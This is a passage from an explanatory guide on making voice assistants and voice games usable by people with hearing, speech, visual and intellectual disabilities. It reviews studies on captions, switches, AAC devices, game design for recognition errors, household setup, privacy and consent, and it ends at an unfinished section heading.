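A person with hearing loss may make a request successfully but miss the answer. Johnna Blair and Saeed Abdullah of Pennsylvania State University interviewed deaf users of assistants and surveyed people with mild to profound hearing loss. Disability Insider's *Smart assistant design improvements for people with hearing disabilities, study finds* reports that even some profoundly deaf people regularly used assistants for tasks such as checking the weather or setting reminders. But the high-pitched female voices that many assistants used by default worked badly with hearing aids, and background noise distracted users. Some could use an assistant only in a quiet home, while facing the device and doing nothing else.

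Blair and Abdullah propose fitting the assistant's voice to the pitch range each user hears best, much as an audiologist adjusts a hearing aid. They also want clearer lights or on-screen feedback. For now, an Echo owner can change how fast Alexa talks and turn on captions for its replies, according to Amazon's *What Hearing Accessibility Options Are Available for Echo Devices?*.

Reading captions takes the user's eyes off the cooking or the other people at the table. Tran's participants ranked captions as by far the most important feature of an ideal system, and wanted them to cover everything spoken, including commands from hearing members of the household. But Amazon describes Alexa Captions only as showing Alexa's responses, so if a hearing brother calls out an answer in a quiz, his deaf sister may read "That's correct" without learning what he said. The family can repeat the answer to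 her in sign or writing, but somebody has to remember to do it every time.

Amazon makes Alexa calls easier to follow with live captions on the Echo Show. It also offers Real Time Text, a typed chat that runs alongside a call or Drop In. A deaf grandfather could read what his granddaughter says and answer by voice, while someone who hears but can't speak could listen and type. Neither feature helps a deafblind user who can't read the screen, though Tran's participants also rated vibration and other tactile feedback as important.

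### Recorded phrases and switches

Recorded requests can also work for people who can't see which recorder they are pressing. Lancioni, Singh and colleagues tested this with six adults aged 30 to 56 at rehabilitation and care centres (*People with intellectual and visual disabilities access basic leisure and communication*, 2020). All had a moderate or moderate to severe intellectual disability, and four were blind. Some spoke in single words, and strangers found much of what the others said hard to understand.

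Each participant had eight recorders, each 8 centimetres square with a picture or a small object on top to identify it. Four held commands for entertainment ("Hey Google shuffle rock") and four held commands for calls ("Hey Google call Janet").

At first the researchers gave the participants only the phone and told them what to say. None of them made a successful request in four to eight sessions. After eight to ten sessions of practice with the recorders, all six used them without help for about a hundred more sessions of roughly ten minutes each. On average they played three or four songs, stories or comedy sketches per session. Five of them also made calls, averaging 1.4 to 3.2 calls per session and spending two to four minutes on them. The sixth man, Elias, was anxious about telephone calls, so he used his recorders to send WhatsApp messages such as "A big kiss to you", and the phone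 read the replies aloud.

The change from complete failure to lasting success is strong evidence that these six people could operate the system, but weaker evidence about their social lives. If nobody answered, the phone played a greeting of about 20 seconds that the relative or staff member had recorded, and the researchers counted listening to it as time on calls. The figures therefore don't show how long participants talked to someone live. Lancioni and colleagues also didn't measure the participants' mood or ask the people they called what the calls were like. On a typical day of two to four sessions, the most frequent caller could have made about a dozen calls in total to his four contacts, and people listed as contacts should know to expect this.

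Each recorder cost $15 to $20, but somebody has to record the phrases and program the phone. In *People with intellectual and multiple disabilities access leisure, communication, and daily activities*, Lancioni, Singh and colleagues (2022) reduced the number of parts by giving four other people a single device with two buttons, one for music or videos and one for calls. After a press, the phone named the available singers or relatives one at a time, every two to four seconds, and the user pressed again at the name they wanted. Choosing this way is slower than using a separate recorder for each person, but a helper can change the names without buying or re-recording anything. All four learned to make calls with it.

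*Low-Cost Technology-Aided Programs for Supporting People With Motor, Visual, and Intellectual Disabilities*, a 2023 study by Lancioni, Singh and colleagues, included two blind participants whose speech was too unclear to operate Google Assistant but clear enough for people who knew them. They used buttons to choose a contact, then recorded a message in their own voice. They sent about five messages a session and received about two, so the technology let them contact people but did not ensure replies. Two other participants made video calls, one of them using sensors on the headrest of her wheelchair. The equipment cost about $500 per person.

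The same four people also listened to short stories and answered questions by choosing between two buttons. They got between 78% and 91% right on the first attempt, compared with about 50% expected from guessing. So some people who can't speak to an assistant can take part in a simple spoken quiz, at least when they aren't competing to answer first.

### Talking to the assistant through an AAC device

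People can use a speech-generating device to give a voice assistant commands, such as "Alexa, play some jazz", just as they use it to talk to other people. Lingraphica, which makes such devices, supplies them with folders of ready-made commands for Alexa and Google Home. It recommends starting with one page containing a few commands that matter to the person. The user can then request a joke or a football score for the whole room with one or two selections, and use the same device to comment on it.

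The wake word may be an obstacle. In the Echo Show study, Alexa did not respond when the tablet's synthetic voice said "Alexa". DeVries and colleagues solved this by playing a recording of a person saying the wake word, followed by the rest of the command in the synthetic voice. One of the 2017 Echo reviewers successfully used a speech-generating device, so the problem may depend on the particular voice or speaker. Families should test the AAC device and the speaker together before buying either. If the wake word fails and the AAC device can play recorded sound, they can try a recorded wake word.

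People without an AAC device can use an Echo Show as a basic one. In 2022, Amazon added a feature that lets users type a phrase for the Echo Show to say aloud, with saved tiles for common phrases such as "I'm hungry" (*Amazon Adds Alexa Gesture Controls and Text-to-Speech to Echo Smart Displays*, 2022). The feature helps users talk with their family more than it helps them control the device. But they can use it only when they are within reach of the screen.

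### Why a touch screen may not be enough

Some people who can't use voice control can't use an ordinary touch screen either. *A Technology-Aided Program to Help People With Intellectual and Multiple Disabilities* (Lancioni, Alberti and colleagues, 2025) describes work with seven adults who had no functional speech and poor control of their hands. With an ordinary touch screen, six of them never managed to play a song or video, and the seventh managed it once. With a screen that accepted heavy presses, long presses, repeated taps and swipes, they succeeded practically every time. The new system also replaced a chain of icons and folders with a choice between two pictures, so the study doesn't show how much of the improvement came from more tolerant touch and how much from fewer steps. Both features are worth asking for, because a device sold as touch-operated may have neither.

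Even someone who taps accurately may compose messages too slowly to keep up with a conversation. People speak at 125 to 185 words a minute, about ten times the usual rate of an AAC user. A woman who composes 15 words a minute would need 32 seconds to say "That's what Dad said about the last one." In that time, a relative talking at 150 words a minute would say 80 words, and the family may have moved on to another subject.

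*One Does Not Simply 'Mm-hmm'* (2025) cites research in which conversation partners saw AAC users as less capable or less engaged when the users' devices lagged behind the conversation. Composing a message also takes attention away from what others are saying. When timing matters most, as with a joke, some AAC users accept less control over the wording to speak sooner. Suggestions from a language model can also save time, provided the user can check them first.

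Quizzes make the delay even more obvious. In the Echo Show study, building a command by touch took six to eight seconds before Alexa began to respond. If a quiz allowed five seconds per answer, a player using that system would run out of time on every question, even when they knew the answer immediately. If the first correct answer won, they would lose to any speaking player who answered correctly within about six seconds. A fixed tile for each possible answer would remove most of this disadvantage, but a menu with several steps would not, even if it worked well in a test where one person controlled a lamp.

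Conversation has no answer tiles, but a saved phrase such as "Wait, I've got something to say" can hold a person's turn while they compose the rest, as long as the family waits. Short responses such as "yeah" and "no way" should also have their own tiles, so that the person can react while someone else is still talking. *It's Complicated* (2026) recommends judging AAC systems partly by how long users take to respond and how often they succeed in getting a turn. A family can make a similar check at dinner by noticing how many of the remarks someone starts to type are still relevant when the device says them.

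## Designing a voice game that people with disabilities can play

A quiz that rewards the fastest answer disadvantages anyone who needs time to speak or to compose a message. People who write their own game can instead decide which words the software has to recognise, how long it waits for an answer and what happens when it misrecognises speech.

### A branching story on a smart speaker

In *Social games are fun*, Greuter, Balandin and Watson (2019) planned a "social stories game" for adults with disabilities who find social situations difficult. Most social skills programmes rely on paid staff, so they are expensive and short. The researchers expected a smart speaker to make practice cheaper and an interactive story to make it playful.

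The plan's name recalls Carol Gray's Social Stories, which are short texts that describe a social situation, its cues and a suitable way to respond. An ordinary Social Story has one course of events, but in a branching story the player's choices determine what happens next. The speaker narrates a scene and asks a question, the player answers aloud, and the software matches the answer to one of a few prepared continuations.

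In an invented example, a colleague sits down next to the player at lunch, and the player can greet her, wait for her to speak or move to another table. "Say hello", "hi" and "I'd talk to her" would all lead to the same next scene. With three choices at each of ten turns, a writer would have to write 59,049 endings (3¹⁰) if the paths never rejoined, so the writer has to bring them back together after a scene or two.

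*Social Adventure* (Greuter, Watson and Balandin, 2022) describes the finished game, in which players make choices in social situations by speaking in everyday language and then learn the social consequences. The researchers tested it with ten adults with intellectual disability to see how engaged they were and how usable the game was with sound alone. They also proposed four design considerations for software that helps people with intellectual disability take part in social activities.

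A usability test with ten people can reveal where players get stuck, but not whether someone who practised greeting a colleague in the game goes on to greet one at work. Social Stories are popular because they cost little and need few outside experts, according to *Cost–utility analysis of Social Stories™ for children with autism spectrum disorder*, but research on the stories themselves doesn't answer this question either. The randomised trial by Wright, Blackwell and colleagues (2024), in *Autism Spectrum Social Stories in Schools Trial 2 (ASSSIST‐2)*, involved autistic children in UK primary schools, and its results are a poor guide to what adults with intellectual disability learn from a smart speaker.

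### Practising alone and playing with other people

*Social Adventure* prepares people to spend time with others but doesn't give them company, because a colleague in a story can't get bored, laugh unexpectedly or suggest another round. People who play together have company during the game, whether or not anyone learns a skill. A designer therefore has to know whether the player wants practice or company. A rehearsal game succeeds if the person later does something they couldn't do before, while a family game succeeds if everybody took part and wants to play again.

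Some games let players practise talking with a real person. *Co-Design of a Virtual Reality Multiplayer Adventure Game for Adolescents* describes Zentastic, in which two to four autistic teenagers go on missions together with a therapist. To board a space shuttle, they have to buy a ticket from an agent, whom the therapist plays.

*A serious game for speech training in dysarthric speakers with Parkinson's disease* describes Treasure Hunters, in which two players find a treasure by telling each other what they know about a map. The game is for people with dysarthria caused by Parkinson's disease or a stroke, and it gives them feedback on loudness and pitch. An earlier comparison with non-game computer exercises found no clear evidence that it worked as speech training, and players differed a lot in how much they liked it. The rules are still worth borrowing for social play, because they give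 each player a reason to listen to the other. A human partner can also understand the words, which is what software does worst with dysarthric speech.

An assistant can also play a small part in an existing game, such as explaining the rules. Researchers at Carleton University asked 14 blind and low-vision board game players what made rules hard to learn, built an Alexa helper to explain them and had nine players evaluate it. They recommended keeping answers short, letting players customise the helper, giving it some social character and making it easy to navigate. If such a helper mishears a question, the player has to ask again but doesn't lose a turn. Families who want a story game can start with an existing one. *Fun with Alexa*, from the American Printing House for the Blind, lists adventure games such as The Magic Door that blind children and teenagers can play alone or with their families.

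Researchers have put less effort into play for its own sake. *The Purpose of Play* (2021) reviewed 66 publications on games for neurodivergent people (autistic people and others whose minds work differently from most people's). Most of the games were for children, and designers had largely decided what the players needed. The games tended to serve education or medicine rather than the players' own interests, which may reasonably disappoint someone who wants a fun evening with family.

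### The dispute over teaching social skills

Social skills training can help people do things they want to do. It is a recommended approach in the United Kingdom for helping autistic adults speak up for themselves and manage everyday life, according to *Fit-for-purpose Psychological Interventions to Support the Well-Being of Autistic Adults*. The programmes in that review covered practical tasks such as making telephone calls and asking for help. Some also explained common social rules to make participants less anxious about them. Someone who wants to talk to a sister but freezes when she answers could benefit from rehearsing the first minute of the call in private, as often as necessary.

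Critics object that such training treats the majority's manners as correct and asks disabled people to imitate them. *Camouflaging Autism in Pursuit of Friendship and Intimate Relationships* argues that the pressure to change falls heavily on autistic people, even though a conversation that goes badly involves two people. *Quest for Empathy* (2025) similarly argues that therapy games present autism as a deficit for the child to correct. Hiding autistic traits to fit in, known as masking, may also do harm. *Redefining autism in adulthood interventions in and through social virtual environments* cites research that associates prolonged masking at work and in education with burnout.

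Nearly all of this evidence concerns autistic people, many of whom have no intellectual disability, so it is unclear how far it applies to adults who do have one. The link with burnout is also only a correlation, and exhaustion may lead people to mask more. But a branching story is open to the criticism regardless of this evidence, because its author invents the consequences. If the colleague at lunch walks away whenever the player avoids eye contact, the game teaches the player that people do this. Many wouldn't, and a player who believes the story may become more anxious about meeting people.

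Defenders of training reply that the person can choose what to learn. *A scoping review of current approaches to strengths-based transition practices* recommends asking about the individual's goals first, adapting to feedback and encouraging people to be themselves. Participants in *Social Skills Through an Autistic Lens* described the harm of having to learn skills that were irrelevant to them or that they already had. Child Trends' *Co-creating a Conversation Skills Game With Young Adults With Intellectual Disabilities*, co-written by two of the young adults involved, describes how people with intellectual and developmental disabilities helped develop and change an online card game about starting, continuing and ending conversations with people they don't know well.

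This reply is convincing only if players can really change the game. Choosing among ten scenes that all reward the same behaviour gives them little control. A better game would let the player pick the situation, reach a good ending in several ways and practise asking others to adapt, for instance by telling a stranger, "Give me a moment, I haven't finished."

The other players can learn something too. *A dual design thinking* accepts that social skills are useful and that studies have found benefits from teaching them, but objects to programmes that try to change only the neurodivergent child. In a family game, for example, a brother who speaks fluently could lose a point each time he finishes someone else's sentence.

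### What recognition errors do to a ten-turn game

Suppose that a voice game has ten turns, and that the device recognises Ruth's answer 95% of the time and Peter's 60% of the time. If each answer succeeds or fails independently of the others, the chance of a game without a single error is the recognition rate multiplied by itself ten times:

Ruth: 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

Peter: 0.60¹⁰ ≈ 0.006

Ruth has an error-free game about three times in five, and Peter about once in 165 games. Peter's 60% rate is realistic because it is close to the average in the Google Home test by Masina and colleagues.

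Retries help a great deal. With two retries, Peter fails a turn only if the device misses all three attempts, which has a probability of 0.4³ = 0.064. He therefore gets through a turn 93.6% of the time, and through ten turns 0.936¹⁰ ≈ 52% of the time. In general, with recognition rate *p*, *r* retries per turn and *n* turns:

chance of finishing = (1 − (1 − *p*)^(*r* + 1))^*n*

| Rules of the game | Ruth finishes (95%) | Peter finishes (60%) |
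|---|---|---|
| Ten turns, no retries | 60% | 0.6% |
| Ten turns, one retry per turn | 98% | 17% |
| Ten turns, two retries per turn | 99.9% | 52% |
| Five turns, two retries per turn | 99.9% | 72% |

Even when Peter finishes all ten turns, he has to repeat himself between four and five times on average. Ruth repeats herself about once every two games. If they play in front of the family, everybody will notice the difference.

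The 52% also overstates Peter's chances, because it assumes that his second and third attempts are as likely to succeed as his first. Suppose, at the opposite extreme, that the device always recognises six of the game's ten answer words when Peter says them and never recognises the other four. If the game chooses words at random, the device still recognises 60% of his answers on average. But he can finish only if none of the four difficult words comes up. The probability of that is 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6% again, and retries would not improve it.

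Real players fall somewhere between these extremes. If the device mishears a word because of how the player pronounces it, it will probably mishear that word again, and people who stutter may find the word harder to say after an interruption. Errors can also cluster on days when the player is tired. Such clustering would give Peter more error-free games than the simple calculation predicts, but also evenings when almost nothing works.

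### Rules that tolerate errors

A designer gains most by making the first attempt more likely to succeed. If Peter's recognition rate rose from 60% to 90%, he would finish 99% of ten-turn games with two retries per turn. Using only a few answer words that sound very different can raise the rate. When a game expects only "kitchen", "garden" or "upstairs", the software can pick the closest of three words instead of searching a whole vocabulary. The best words depend on the player, so it makes sense to choose them with the ten-phrase home test. Shorter words are not always better, as Senette's participant found with "stop".

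Limiting players to a small vocabulary makes the story less open, which is a loss in a game like *Social Adventure*, where players answer in everyday language. A compromise is to accept a free answer first and offer the fixed words only if the software can't interpret it. Several words can also lead to the same branch, so a player who can't say "garden" clearly can say "outside".

Games built on generative assistants can go further and accept almost any answer. *LETGAMES* (2026) presents a game for people with cognitive impairment in which a language model runs the story. The model has instructions to count exploration, partial memories and any reasonable attempt as a success, and to record a failure only in cases such as an impossible action, a request for an item that doesn't exist or severe confusion about recent events.

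In a voice game, these rules would need a safeguard against speech recognition errors. If the player says "open the door" and the recogniser produces "open the drawer" in a room without a drawer, the model may treat the recogniser's mistake as the player's confusion. It should check what the player said before it records any confusion.

Turns should have no countdown, so that a player can take 30 seconds to find a word or build an answer on a speech-generating device without penalty. A silent player may be thinking, may have missed the question or may have left the room. The game can repeat the question and its options after a long silence and whenever the player asks, but repeating them too often will interrupt a player who is still composing an answer. After a few unanswered prompts, the game should save its place and stop.

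A second input lets the player continue when speech keeps failing. This could be a tile on a screen, a switch or a button that plays a recorded word. It should be available from the first turn, because if it appears only after three failed attempts, the player has to fail in front of the others before using it. Other players should be able to use it too, so that using it does not reveal a disability. *Social experiences of people with disabilities in playing (in)accessible digital games* (Beeston, 2020) found that adapted ways of playing can clash with other players' ideas of how a game should work, and can reveal a disability that the person had not meant to disclose.

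Players also need some challenge. Henry (2020), in *Designing Accessible Voice User Interfaces for Games*, reports on a voice game for children aged three to six. Its designers recommend starting with easy levels and gradually making them harder. In a voice game, the choices or puzzles can become harder while the answers remain easy to say, so that the later levels don't mostly test pronunciation.

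Players in a shared game can have roles of different difficulty. It is better to give Peter as many turns as everyone else and make each one easier to say. He might make the group's decisions with single words that the device recognises well, while Ruth describes what the characters do. Giving him only three of the ten turns would raise his chance of getting through all of them to 82%, but he would spend most of the game listening.

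### Speech-generating devices as game controllers

Henry also described plans to let people who don't speak play the children's game through the synthetic voice of a speech-generating device. In a separate study, *Exploring Engagement Opportunities for Autistic Children*, Garrison, MacNeil and colleagues (2025) have since tried the idea with another game. They worked with five autistic children aged three to five who were learning to use such devices at a university clinic. The clinic's therapists had noticed that the children liked colouring, so the researchers made a colouring game.

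A laptop showed a picture of animals, and a voice asked, for example, what colour the pig should be. The child pressed a colour on the device, which spoke the word, and the pig changed colour. The laptop's screen did not respond to touch. A hidden researcher ran the game over a video call, listening for colours and filling in the picture by hand. A therapist or another familiar adult sat with the child.

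| Child | Turns | Time with the game | What got in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girl, 4 | 13 | 360 s | Game moved on before she had coloured the background |
| Boy, 4 | 7 | 46 s | Pressed keys on the laptop and closed the game by accident |
| Boy, 4 | 1 | 20 s | Took 50 seconds and five prompts to choose, then left |
| Boy, 5 | 2 | 13 s | Couldn't find the colour he wanted on his device |
| Boy, 3 | 5 | 56 s | Game couldn't hear his choice, and he left during the delay |

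All five children made at least one choice that changed the picture. The girl soon worked out the connection and kept looking back and forth between the game and her device. The adult with the boy who made only one choice said he sat and paid attention for longer than in other clinic activities. The children also turned to other people a few times. The girl looked to her adult companion for help, and the youngest boy turned to his companion twice and to another child once as the picture changed.

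Most of these obstacles had little to do with the quality of the synthetic speech. The four-colour page on one boy's device didn't match the colours he could see in the game, so designers should check that every answer is on the player's device and easy to find. With a ten-second limit, the boy who took 50 seconds would have missed his turn. But in a room with other children, background noise sometimes kept the researcher from hearing a choice, and an adult had to repeat it. A direct connection between the device and the game would avoid that problem, but Garrison and colleagues point out that manufacturers usually don't allow changes to their devices.

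An automatic game would probably have worked less well. When the girl wanted to finish the background, the researcher returned to the earlier picture, although this wasn't in the planned script. Software would also have kept playing questions about the pig after a child had walked away. The study was small and exploratory and had no comparison game. It shows at most that young children can control a game this way for a few minutes, not that the game improved their use of the devices or that they would play with siblings.

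### Adjusting a shared game to each player

The best evidence on adapting one game to players of very different abilities comes from a game without voice control. Piazzalunga, Ravazzani and colleagues developed Elemental, a movement game in which several people control one small dragon (*Inclusive and Collaborative Exergame for Adults With Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities*, 2026). Eleven adults aged 19 to 36 tried it in Lecco, Italy. An educator who knew them rated their intellectual disabilities as ranging from mild to profound.

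In the first minigame, Igloo, each player had ten seconds to collect an object that appeared on the screen. Players tried up to four ways of controlling it, without individual adjustments: pressing coloured buttons, tilting a tablet, moving their hands in front of a sensor or their whole body in front of a camera. People with more severe disabilities collected fewer objects, with a correlation of −0.87 between severity and accuracy. A correlation of −1 would mean that accuracy fell with every increase in severity.

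In later sessions the group played Volcano, working together to guide the dragon out of a volcano. The researchers assigned each person controls that had suited them in Igloo, as far as the equipment allowed. Educators chose adjustments such as stronger contrast, fewer distractions, smaller movements or an on-screen figure that demonstrated what to do. The correlation was now 0.24 and was not statistically significant.

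Piazzalunga and colleagues conclude that personal adjustments can remove differences in performance. The individual scores suggest a less encouraging explanation. Averaging each player's typical accuracy within the severity groups gives these figures:

| Intellectual disability | People | Igloo, no adjustments | Volcano, with adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 5 | 100% | 55% |
| Moderate | 3 | 97% | 72% |
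| Severe or profound | 3 | 60% | 67% |

The gap closed mainly because people with mild disabilities scored much lower in Volcano than in Igloo, while those with severe or profound disabilities scored only slightly higher. Accuracy was also measured differently in the two minigames. In Igloo it was the share of objects a player collected, and in Volcano it was the share of a player's steering movements made during their own turn. Volcano encouraged players to suggest directions during other people's turns, but every suggestion lowered their accuracy.

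Two players, one with a severe and one with a profound disability, also had an adjustment that moved the dragon on automatically after a long pause. This may have raised their scores, depending on how the software counted those moves. The players also had more practice by then and were in differently mixed groups, so the study can't separate the effect of the adjustments from the effects of practice and grouping. With only 11 people, the 95% confidence interval for the second correlation runs from −0.48 to 0.79, so a substantial disadvantage for people with more severe disabilities remains possible.

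The rules of the game Volcano are more useful to a designer than the study's correlations. Each player controlled one direction, so the dragon could escape only if everybody contributed. Players' median ratings were 4.5 out of 5 for enjoyment and 4 out of 5 for having played with their teammates.

In a voice version, each of four players could control one direction with a single word. Peter would need only one word that the device recognises reliably, and he could choose it himself. He could say "banana" for "left" if the device recognised it more easily.

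When a game makes every player essential, the whole group has to wait if the device fails to recognise one of them. Moving the dragon automatically would end the wait, but it would also take Peter's turn away from him. The game could first repeat the question and let the others call out suggestions, as in Volcano, and then let Peter make the move with a button. An automatic move is still useful for a player who can't manage any of these, provided that player or someone who knows them well has agreed to it before the game starts.

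## Setting up the assistant with the person and the household

Someone, often a relative or support worker rather than the person who will use the assistant, has to switch on the longer listening time, record the phrases and make the tiles. If the helper skips a step, the speaker gives little indication of it, so the family sees, for example, a man asking for his sister without success but not the reason it fails.

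The University of Pittsburgh's *Smart Speaker Training* project attributes limited use of smart speakers to privacy concerns and to a lack of time, knowledge and support to find the uses that matter. The researchers also note that few studies test ways of helping, so advice on setup rests mostly on accounts of what went wrong.

### The order of work

It makes sense to begin by agreeing with the person what the speaker is for. Otherwise, it may end up being used only for the most common tasks. *Voice Assistant Utilization among the Disability Community for Independent Living* (Esquivel, Gill and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 48 articles and 281 social media posts and found that these were controlling interfaces, setting reminders and controlling equipment at home. These tasks are useful, but they don't connect the person with family or friends. A man who wants to talk to his sister might put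 his purpose as "I want to phone Anna after dinner". Someone who doesn't speak could choose from photographs of people and activities.

In the review, the articles listed mental effort, misrecognised speech, privacy and the lack of non-verbal control as barriers, while complaints in the posts were mainly about misrecognised speech and limited functions. A helper can address some of these problems in advance by keeping the first setup small and including a button or touch option.

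The best room for the assistant depends largely on what it will be used for. A bedroom suits private calls, and one of Bleakley's participants who stammered found it much easier to speak there than in the family kitchen. A speaker for quizzes belongs in the living room, away from the television and, if it has a screen, close enough for everyone to use it.

The next step is to set up the accounts and contacts. The APH ConnectCenter's two-day Echo training for blind people covered the Amazon account, passwords, the payment card and low-cost internet. A relative who uses their own account to save time may also bring in their own contacts, so that "call Anna" rings the wrong Anna. Each contact should be saved under the name the person actually says, such as "Sis" for a sister. A test call will show whether calling works at both ends.

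Some assistants offer voice training at this stage. Be Connected's *Setting up a voice assistant*, an Australian government lesson, explains that this teaches Google's assistant to recognise who is speaking but doesn't teach it the language. If a family expects voice training to make the assistant understand a person with dysarthria and it doesn't, they may wrongly conclude that no assistant ever will.

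The helper can then teach a few phrases, starting with those that passed the home test and always including one that stops the device. According to Cardiff University's *Exploring smart technology in social care settings*, people with learning disabilities sometimes forgot the wake word or the right wording. A card beside the speaker can help, with pictures for anyone who doesn't read. One parent in *What's going to happen after I'm gone?* (Tyshka, Macklem-Zabel and colleagues, 2026) uses a picture list for her son's shopping and circles what he needs each week. He confuses Siri by including too much information when he texts his father, so he might do better with one short, practised sentence.

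After a few weeks, the helper should come back and ask which requests work and which ones the person has given up on. New functions are best added one at a time, so that it is easier to tell which change caused a problem.

Each omission can later pass for a limitation of the user:

| Step left out | What the household sees later | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing the purpose | "He isn't interested in it" | Whether the speaker does anything he wanted |
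| Choosing the room | "She goes quiet when she has to use it" | Whether her requests work when she is alone |
| Setting up contacts | "He can't manage phone calls" | Whether Anna is listed under the name he says |
| Teaching phrases | "She keeps saying it wrong" | Whether anyone practised with her and left a reminder |
| Returning | "He used to be able to do this" | Whether an update, a new password or a changed number broke the request |

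### Eight weeks at five Australian sites

Nadeeshani, Johnstone and colleagues (2026), in *I Can Do It*, studied how 17 adults with intellectual disabilities and four support workers adopted voice assistants with screens. The adults, some of whom also had autism, cerebral palsy or rarer conditions, attended a programme of science, technology and arts activities at five sites of an Australian disability organisation. The researchers introduced a Google Nest Hub and, three weeks later, an Amazon Echo Show 8. They observed 240 hours of activity over eight weeks, collected the devices' logs and held interviews before the devices arrived and at weeks four and eight.

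The logs contain 260 requests, 234 of them to the Nest Hub. Each person made about 15 requests on average in eight weeks, fewer than Senette's participant with Down syndrome typically made in a day. She had a speaker at home, whereas these adults shared theirs in group sessions. The study is therefore more informative about learning to use an assistant than about living with one. The Echo also arrived late, so the two devices cannot be compared fairly.

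About 15% of the Nest Hub requests failed. The published counts of successes don't quite add up, but 35 failures in 234 requests is consistent with that rate. Mispronunciation accounted for 16 failures, ambiguous questions for ten and timeouts for nine. The assistant confused "leader" with "ladder" and "sandwich" with "Swedish". The true failure rate was probably higher, because the logs don't include times when the wake word failed.

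One woman's error rate fell from 39% in the first four weeks to 12% in the last four, after she began to prepare and rehearse her questions. She also had more practice by then, and because each person made few requests, her percentages may rest on a small number of attempts. Still, rehearsal is free, so it is worth trying before anyone decides that a person can't use the device.

Participants got help from staff and also helped one another by repeating commands, demonstrating wording and suggesting another try. In shared housing, a housemate who has mastered the speaker may be a better teacher than a relative who visits once a week, if both housemates like the idea.

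A correct answer could still be too hard to understand. When asked about an apple, the assistant gave an explanation at roughly the reading level of a 12- to 14-year-old. Someone who walks away after such a reply may seem to have lost interest but may not have understood it. During setup, the helper can ask the person what an answer meant and, if it was too hard, teach them to ask for a simpler one. Nadeeshani and colleagues want makers to simplify replies and let users adjust how long the assistant listens. They also recommend alternatives to speech, since three participants who spoke little or not at all had trouble throughout the study.

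Some participants greeted the devices and commented on their answers. The researchers cautiously suggest that this added to a sense of connection without replacing human company. But other people were always present at the group sessions, whereas someone using a speaker in a bedroom may be alone.

### Training and handing over

The Pittsburgh researchers have developed START (Smart Speaker Training and Accompanying Resource Toolkits), a training programme for adults with visual or motor impairments who want to use Alexa. They were recruiting for a trial in April 2026, according to *Research Participation Request* (2026), a notice on a National Federation of the Blind mailing list. Each participant first spends 45 to 60 minutes with an assessor choosing two or three personal goals. The training takes two to three hours, spread over up to two weeks. The participant and assessor then review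 progress and give a final rating four weeks later. The comparison programme uses material from Amazon's accessibility initiative. The trial has no published results yet.

The recruitment material doesn't make clear how participants are assigned to the two programmes. The notice describes random assignment to one or the other, but also says that participants will complete both. A University of Pittsburgh flyer, *Volunteers Needed for Smart Speaker Training Research*, has participants review Amazon's material first and an online training programme second. If everyone follows that order, participants could do better after START simply because they have had more practice.

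Participants also need internet access, a smartphone or computer, conversational English and at least a fifth-grade reading level, roughly that of a ten-year-old. Even a very good result would be weak evidence about adults who can't read. Households can still use the method of choosing two or three goals at the start and rating them a month after the training, when the novelty has begun to wear off.

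Some people will need much more teaching than START offers. In *Mainstream Smart Home Technology–Based Intervention to Enhance Functional Independence* by Ding, Morris and colleagues, an occupational therapist led installation, setup and up to eight training sessions for 17 people who used powered wheelchairs. The participants attended every session, which suggests that they thought the training was worth their time. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how many sessions were necessary.

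The person who does the teaching may not be there a year later. Tyshka and colleagues interviewed 16 parents from 13 families whose adult children, aged 20 to 46, were preparing for semi-independent living. Parents in this position know things that no manual contains, such as that their son needs a second prompt before he starts the laundry, or that his medication will take longer after a difficult morning. The researchers cite evidence that skills that were stable at home can deteriorate quickly after a move, and that staff turnover and setup time discourage the use of technology.

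Much of this knowledge about a smart speaker fits on one page: the phrases that work, the settings that matter, how long to wait before helping, and what to do when the speaker is off. Without that page, a new support worker may repeat every request for the man from the first day and never find out that he could make most of them himself.

### Who can hear or read the requests

Nadeeshani and colleagues got their logs from Google My Activity and Alexa Voice History, where account holders can look up past requests. Anyone else who can sign in to the account can generally do the same. If a man uses an assistant through his mother's account, his questions about money, sex or moving out may appear on her phone the same day.

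The maker may keep the audio as well, and its rules can change after the purchase. In March 2025, Amazon withdrew a setting that had let owners of a few Echo models stop the audio of their requests from being sent to the company. Opening the privacy settings on the day of setup is safer than relying on an old guide. The person and the helper can check together whether the company saves recordings, for how long, whether its staff may listen to them, and how to delete them. They need to check again at the return visit, because a new assistant may come with new terms.

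A voice assistant's recording, location and purchase settings can be hard to understand. Researchers at Cardiff University developed an Alexa skill that explains them in plain language. They observed that older adults and people with a learning disability who used the skill understood their settings better than those who used the standard app.

Parkinson's and Alzheimer's disease can both change how people speak, so even a recorded request for some jazz may contain signs of illness. Recordings from several years might show a decline. These signs are differences between groups and can't reliably diagnose an individual, so someone could also infer a disease the speaker doesn't have. Keeping only the text removes the sound of the voice, but a list of medication reminders can still disclose a condition.

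Other people in the home need privacy too. If a housemate refuses a microphone in a shared room, a bedroom is usually the better place. Support workers deserve a say because they can't easily avoid a room they work in. Visitors need to know that the speaker is there and that they can ask someone to mute it. But voice commands can't unmute a muted speaker. If the user can't reach the button, whoever muted the speaker has to unmute it before leaving, or the next call to Anna will fail and her brother won't be able to tell why.

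### Consent when understanding is limited

In *Smart-speaker technology and intellectual disabilities*, Smith, Sumner and colleagues (2023) gave speakers to people with mild to moderate intellectual disability but excluded people with severe intellectual disability, who could not give fully informed consent. That rule is defensible for research, but it means the trial provides no evidence on the people for whom consent is hardest. A family can't simply adopt the same rule, because it would deny the speaker's music and calls to everyone who doesn't understand data storage.

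Dividing the decision into parts makes it easier. A man may be able to answer "Do you want this in your room?" and "Is it all right if Mum sees what you asked?" without understanding what a server is. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 treats capacity as specific to each decision, and requires others to take all practicable steps to help someone decide before treating them as unable to. A demonstration may help more than an explanation. After the person makes a request, the helper can open the history on the phone and play the recording, which shows the person the most important fact, that their voice is recorded and can be played back.

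Consent to a music player doesn't cover a camera, a payment card or a generative assistant that remembers earlier conversations. The helper should ask again whenever one of these is added, when somebody moves in, and at each return visit. Between visits, a person who unplugs the speaker, covers it or leaves whenever it talks may be withdrawing consent without saying so. They may also just dislike the noise, and moving the speaker or turning it down for a week would help to tell which.

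If a person can't understand the recordings at all, someone else has to decide for them under local rules. The best choice is usually the least intrusive setup that serves the purpose. For calls to a sister, that might mean two buttons, no camera, no stored audio and no purchases.

### How much access a carer should have

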